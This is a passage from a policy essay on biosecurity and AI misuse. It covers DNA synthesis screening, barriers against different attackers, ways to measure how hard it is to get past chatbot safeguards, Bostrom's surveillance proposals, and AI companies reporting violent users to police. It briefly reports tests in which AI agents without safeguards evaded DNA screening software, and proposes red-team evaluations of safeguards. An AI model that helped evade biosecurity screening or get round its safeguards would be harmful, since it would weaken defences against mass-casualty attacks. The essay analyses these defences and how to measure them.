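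The team treated this as computer scientists treat a software flaw, telling governments and the makers of the programs before publishing anything. The repair took about ten months. After the patch, the programs caught on average 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. The team gave its most sensitive data to an international biosecurity organization, which vets anyone who asks for it. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful, and the missed 3% may include many that do nothing.

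SecureBio tests how well a general AI agent can evade commercial screening software. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, and GPT-6 Astra had earlier scored 72.8%. OpenAI has not released either model without safeguards, but the scores suggest that screening depends partly on the barriers around AI models, so the two protections should not be treated as fully independent. If safeguards stopped 90% of would-be attackers and screening stopped 95% of the rest, one in 200 would get past both. If an open model let everyone past the first barrier and half of them past the second, one in two would get through, a hundred times as many.

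The law is also patchy. US rules issued in 2024 required scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The Belfer Center notes that screening requirements still do not cover the whole private market. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The British government's guidance of October 2024 was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers across the EU to screen.

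Most large gene synthesis companies already screen orders voluntarily. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, account for about 80% of the world's capacity. But a refused customer can turn to the other 20%, and under voluntary rules companies don't have to tell each other about refusals. Compulsory screening would add very little burden for honest scientists, since most of their orders are already screened. It would also still work against someone who runs an open model privately, whereas safeguards on hosted models would not.

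### Which barrier stops whom

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each barrier works against different attackers in late 2026. DNA screening applies only to biological attacks.

| Attacker | Safeguards on hosted models | Keeping the best weights closed | Chip controls | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive loner | Often enough to end the attempt | Works until open models catch up | No direct effect | Strong |
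| Patient loner | Cause delay and a risk of discovery | Works until open models catch up | No direct effect | Strong where suppliers screen |
| Organized group | Partial, as Boko Haram and the Yemeni cell showed | Works until open models catch up | Weak | Moderate |
| Approved scientist | Weak, because the company has granted access | Weak | No direct effect | Weak |
| Major state | Weak | Moderate, because a state may steal them | Strongest of the four | Almost none |

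The barriers are strongest against the people Amodei worries about most, disturbed individuals with little skill or patience, and weakest against insiders and states, who usually have the means already. Hackers face fewer barriers than people seeking a pathogen because they don't have to order anything. Once an open model matches the best hosted models at hacking, little control over access will remain, and defence will depend on how much vulnerable software people have fixed.

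People who favour restriction and people who would rather prepare for the spread of these abilities disagree partly about how long an open model takes to match the first closed model to reach a dangerous level of ability. Evaluators could measure this delay by choosing a few fixed tests, such as troubleshooting in virology and writing exploits, and publishing the dates when a closed model and an open model first reached that level on each. They would test the open models with their refusals removed. If the delay in biology turned out to be two years, restricting access would give governments time to stockpile masks and begin refitting buildings. Project Glasswing had too little time for most of the repairs before Fable 5's release, and a three-month delay would be only a few weeks longer. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would help establish when a closed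 model first reached a dangerous level, because it would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities.

The other quantity is how much work it takes to get past a hosted model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service mentions that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a single method that defeats ChatGPT's biology safeguards generally. A bounty helps find flaws, but if nobody wins it, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were good or few people tried. An independent evaluator could repeat GAO's exercise with the pieces it lacked: many testers with different levels of skill, a randomly chosen group who have only a search engine, and a new round for each major model. The evaluator would publish how long the testers took and how many lost their accounts first, but keep their methods secret. Safeguards on hosted models would add almost nothing to the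 delay before open models catch up if most novices got through in an afternoon, but if even skilled testers needed weeks and lost several accounts, the safeguards would be keeping out nearly everyone except organized groups.

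## Surveillance and its cost to liberty

If threats cannot deter some attackers, and they will eventually get the means to attack, a government can still try to find them before they act. Bostrom calls this preventive policing. In its strongest form, the police could reliably intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already block many such attacks. How many depends on how long the preparations take and whether they look different from innocent activity.

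### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate unseen. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. People and programs watch the officers for abuse.

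He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For today's 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 is the price the technology would have to fall to, not an estimate of its present price. He adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason for mass surveillance, and that the reason is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely. He gives no overall verdict on whether to adopt it. He says very little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but he mentions that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that people who feel permanently on the record may stop saying anything unusual. Hanson objects in his Overcoming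 Bias post that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers.

### Building it before the danger appears

A surveillance system like this would take many years to build, and someone could invent an easy weapon of mass destruction with very little warning. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on.

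He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Governments do legislate hastily when frightened. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened its surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a frightened government might also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could steer research away from the most dangerous ones. That would be far less intrusive, but it requires predicting future inventions.

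Surveillance in one country would not be enough if a single attack could kill people everywhere, because a pathogen released abroad would still reach it. Bostrom concludes that every state would then have to monitor its people. A state that refused, even to protect privacy, would endanger the others, much as a failed state does when it shelters terrorists, so some global authority would have to make it comply. He accepts that this creates a single point of failure, since a world government with a bad ideology might never allow alternatives. Universal monitoring would also require dictators to build surveillance systems that many of them would want anyway.

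### Thirty plotters among three million

The earlier example had 3 million people with the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, 30 of whom try in a given year. Suppose a detector catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 27 plotters and about 30,000 innocent people, so someone it flags has a 0.09% chance of being a plotter. The chance is this low, even with a fairly accurate detector, because innocent people outnumber plotters by 100,000 to one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine innocent people in a million.

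A second check helps a great deal. If human reviewers are as accurate as the detector and err independently of it, they flag 24 plotters and 300 innocent people. A third such check leaves 22 plotters and three innocent people. But each check also misses some plotters, and the three together miss eight of the 30. Real reviewers would do worse, because whatever misled the software may mislead them too.

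How a government should respond to an alarm therefore depends on how much the response would hurt an innocent person. Bostrom expects that after bombs had destroyed a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The first detector flags about 1,100 innocent people per plotter, which is too many even by that standard. Bostrom also mentions milder options, such as barring people under weak suspicion from buying certain materials, or requiring only people on a watch list to wear the tag.

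Plotters are especially hard to find in chatbot conversations because people also discuss violence when they are writing fiction, studying history or frightened by the news. If a chatbot had 500 million users, and one in 100,000 was planning violence, the same detector would flag 4,500 planners and 5 million other people. A company can reasonably respond to such an unreliable alarm with a more cautious answer or a human review, but not by calling the police.

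### What AI companies report

OpenAI reviews users' conversations in stages, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags conversations, and trained staff read them in context and can close the account. The most worrying cases are investigated further. If investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk to others, the company notifies the police, even if the user never named a target, a method and a time.

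OpenAI used to report few users to the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives a figure of about 15 to 30 cases a year. Some of the company's investigators wanted to report far more. Its lawyers argued for users' privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who acted out an attack on his own school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. This is weak evidence that the decision was right, since even if the risk of an attack had been 10%, there would usually have been no attack.

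In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026), OpenAI considered this but found no credible or imminent planning, and only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at a school, and then herself.

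Families and the province have sued OpenAI. The company later discovered that the attacker had a second account, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. It says its revised rules would send the same case to the police today. It is much less clear whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew her, as Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* describes. They had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns from it. A report about violent fantasies might have given them information they needed, or it might only have added to her file.

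OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is more than 25 times its earlier rate. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. It plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027 and to let ChatGPT end conversations with users who fixate on violence.

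Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. An image of abuse is illegal in itself, and software can match known images, whereas a violent conversation is only evidence of intent, and the user may not intend any harm.

### A duty to warn

American law already has a model for compulsory warnings, and *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (Lior, 2026) considers applying it to AI companies. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's supreme court ruled in 1976 that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable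 steps to protect that person.

A therapist knows a few dozen patients, whereas an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical training. Lior expects many false alarms, and adds in Fortune (2026) that companies might monitor less to have less to act on. They would have this incentive if their duty to act covered only dangers they had noticed. Requiring them to look for dangers would remove the incentive, but it would subject every conversation to surveillance.

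The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a compromise in which companies would have to publish and follow a policy on violent users, and staff would review each case before referring credible, specific and imminent threats to the police. Companies would have no general duty to monitor. These rules probably would not have changed the decision about Van Rootselaar in 2025, because OpenAI's threshold was much the same, but outsiders could have seen the threshold and debated it. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, also wants that kind of scrutiny, and warns that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police.

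Legislators have so far focused on what chatbots say and on users in crisis. In September 2026, California adopted a law whose crisis protocol covers suicide and self-harm by children, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Canada's Bill C-34 would also require companies to have protocols for crises involving violence (CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)). According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, companies would not have to search for harmful content, and penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill on 1 December, and HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026) reports fears that platforms would suppress lawful speech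 to avoid fines.

### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to keep order. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier applied this idea to advanced AI in a 2025 paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They think AI could produce a "despotic Leviathan" by making surveillance and control much easier, or an "absent Leviathan" by giving private groups so much power that the state loses its authority. They recommend technical safeguards, human oversight and rules that adapt as the technology changes.

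*The Shattered Leviathan* criticizes the assumption that every actor wants power or security. Some people want to destroy institutions, and offering them a share in government would only bring them closer to their target. According to the essay, stopping them would probably require close monitoring of what people ask AI systems, because much of the planning for an attack looks harmless. The state might also have to control what information AI gives out and vet the beliefs of anyone who helps oversee it. These measures push the state towards despotism, but if it does nothing, attacks may destroy public trust in it.

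This is a gap in the original argument, but the essay's cases do not show that the police needed mass surveillance. Almost two years before the subway attack, local health officials in Tokyo had complaints about Aum Shinrikyo's building and a sample from it, but nobody tested the sample for anthrax until years after the attack. In the United States, a federal privacy board likewise found in 2014 that the government's bulk collection of telephone records after 2001 had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation it could identify. Governments could apparently gain a good deal by following up on what they already know. That may help less in future if a person working alone with an AI gives neighbours less to notice.

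The essay's proposals are milder than its diagnosis would suggest. They include identity checks and tests of how AI systems respond to malicious users whose motives make no obvious sense.

### Looking in fewer places

Searching a smaller group makes false alarms less of a problem. Suppose 3,000 of the 3 million capable people order a sensitive kind of DNA, and 15 of the 30 plotters are among them. The same detector would flag about 14 plotters and 30 innocent people, so nearly one alarm in three would be correct, and nobody would have to watch the other 2,997,000. But this search would miss the 15 plotters who never order the DNA. Bostrom suggests starting with such measures, including background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials, but warns that they cover only some dangers and perhaps only for a time. They would not stop a hacker or someone making easy nukes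 from glass and metal.

Warrants limit surveillance in a different way, by requiring the police to show a judge why they suspect a particular person. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that Canada's constitution also requires a search law to intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. Governments made only 146 requests for the content of OpenAI users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. Warrants do little to find a loner whom nobody suspects yet. A company's own monitoring can find such a person because the company reads flagged conversations without a warrant. For the same reason, a broad reporting duty could give the police the results of searches that no judge would have allowed them to make.

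Canada's Bill C-22 would loosen these limits. Companies would have to keep more data about their customers' communications, and officials could demand some information without a warrant. More than 20 civil society groups have objected, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The government's examples include extortion over WhatsApp, a serious but very ordinary crime. Powers that a society accepts for fear of a catastrophe would probably come to be used against crimes like this too.

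Technology could make monitoring less intrusive. Under what Bostrom calls "structured transparency", several independent bodies would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the details they needed. For instance, a court, a privacy regulator and the police might each hold part of the key that reveals a flagged person's name. Bostrom thinks this may be technically possible but is unsure it would work in practice, and he notes that other governments might copy the system without the safeguards. The safeguards would protect the privacy of innocent people who set off no alarm, but they wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms, so the 30,000 innocent people flagged would still need investigating.

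Monitoring chatbots, however discreetly, also misses anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. To close that gap, a government would have to watch the computer or the person using it. The freedom tag does this with a camera that captures the screen, so the government has no encryption to break.

### When the risk of tyranny is worth taking

At Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year from engineered epidemics with AI help, a Panopticon that prevented every one of them would cost about $82 million per life saved. American transport regulators consider it worth spending around $14 million. But a yearly chance of about 1 in 15,000 of an event that killed 1.2 billion people would be enough to justify the money. So the money matters less than the danger to liberty, and surveillance is worth that danger only if

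**chance of catastrophe × share prevented × harm of catastrophe > added chance of tyranny × harm of tyranny**

Suppose that, over a century, surveillance would halve the chance of a catastrophe and add 2 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, surveillance lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, and is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as the tyranny. If the chance is 20%, surveillance lowers it by 10 percentage points, and is worthwhile unless the tyranny would be more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a tyranny able to detect every rebel might never end, while humanity could recover from some catastrophes that meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

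Catching half of the people who want to cause a catastrophe would also prevent far fewer than half of all catastrophes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5% or 10%, because some weapons would be so destructive that a single remaining attacker could devastate civilization. Ćirković's fear that surveillance would create more such people is somewhat less serious for the same reason, since doubling their number would add only a similar amount to the risk. But the small effect of catching half of them is a severe problem for any system that is not nearly perfect and worldwide. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, such a system would lower it by at most 2 percentage points, which is no more than the tyranny risk it added.

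Checks on a few dangerous materials are much easier to justify, because they add far less to the chance of tyranny. A government that misused a register of DNA orders would learn very little about its political opponents.
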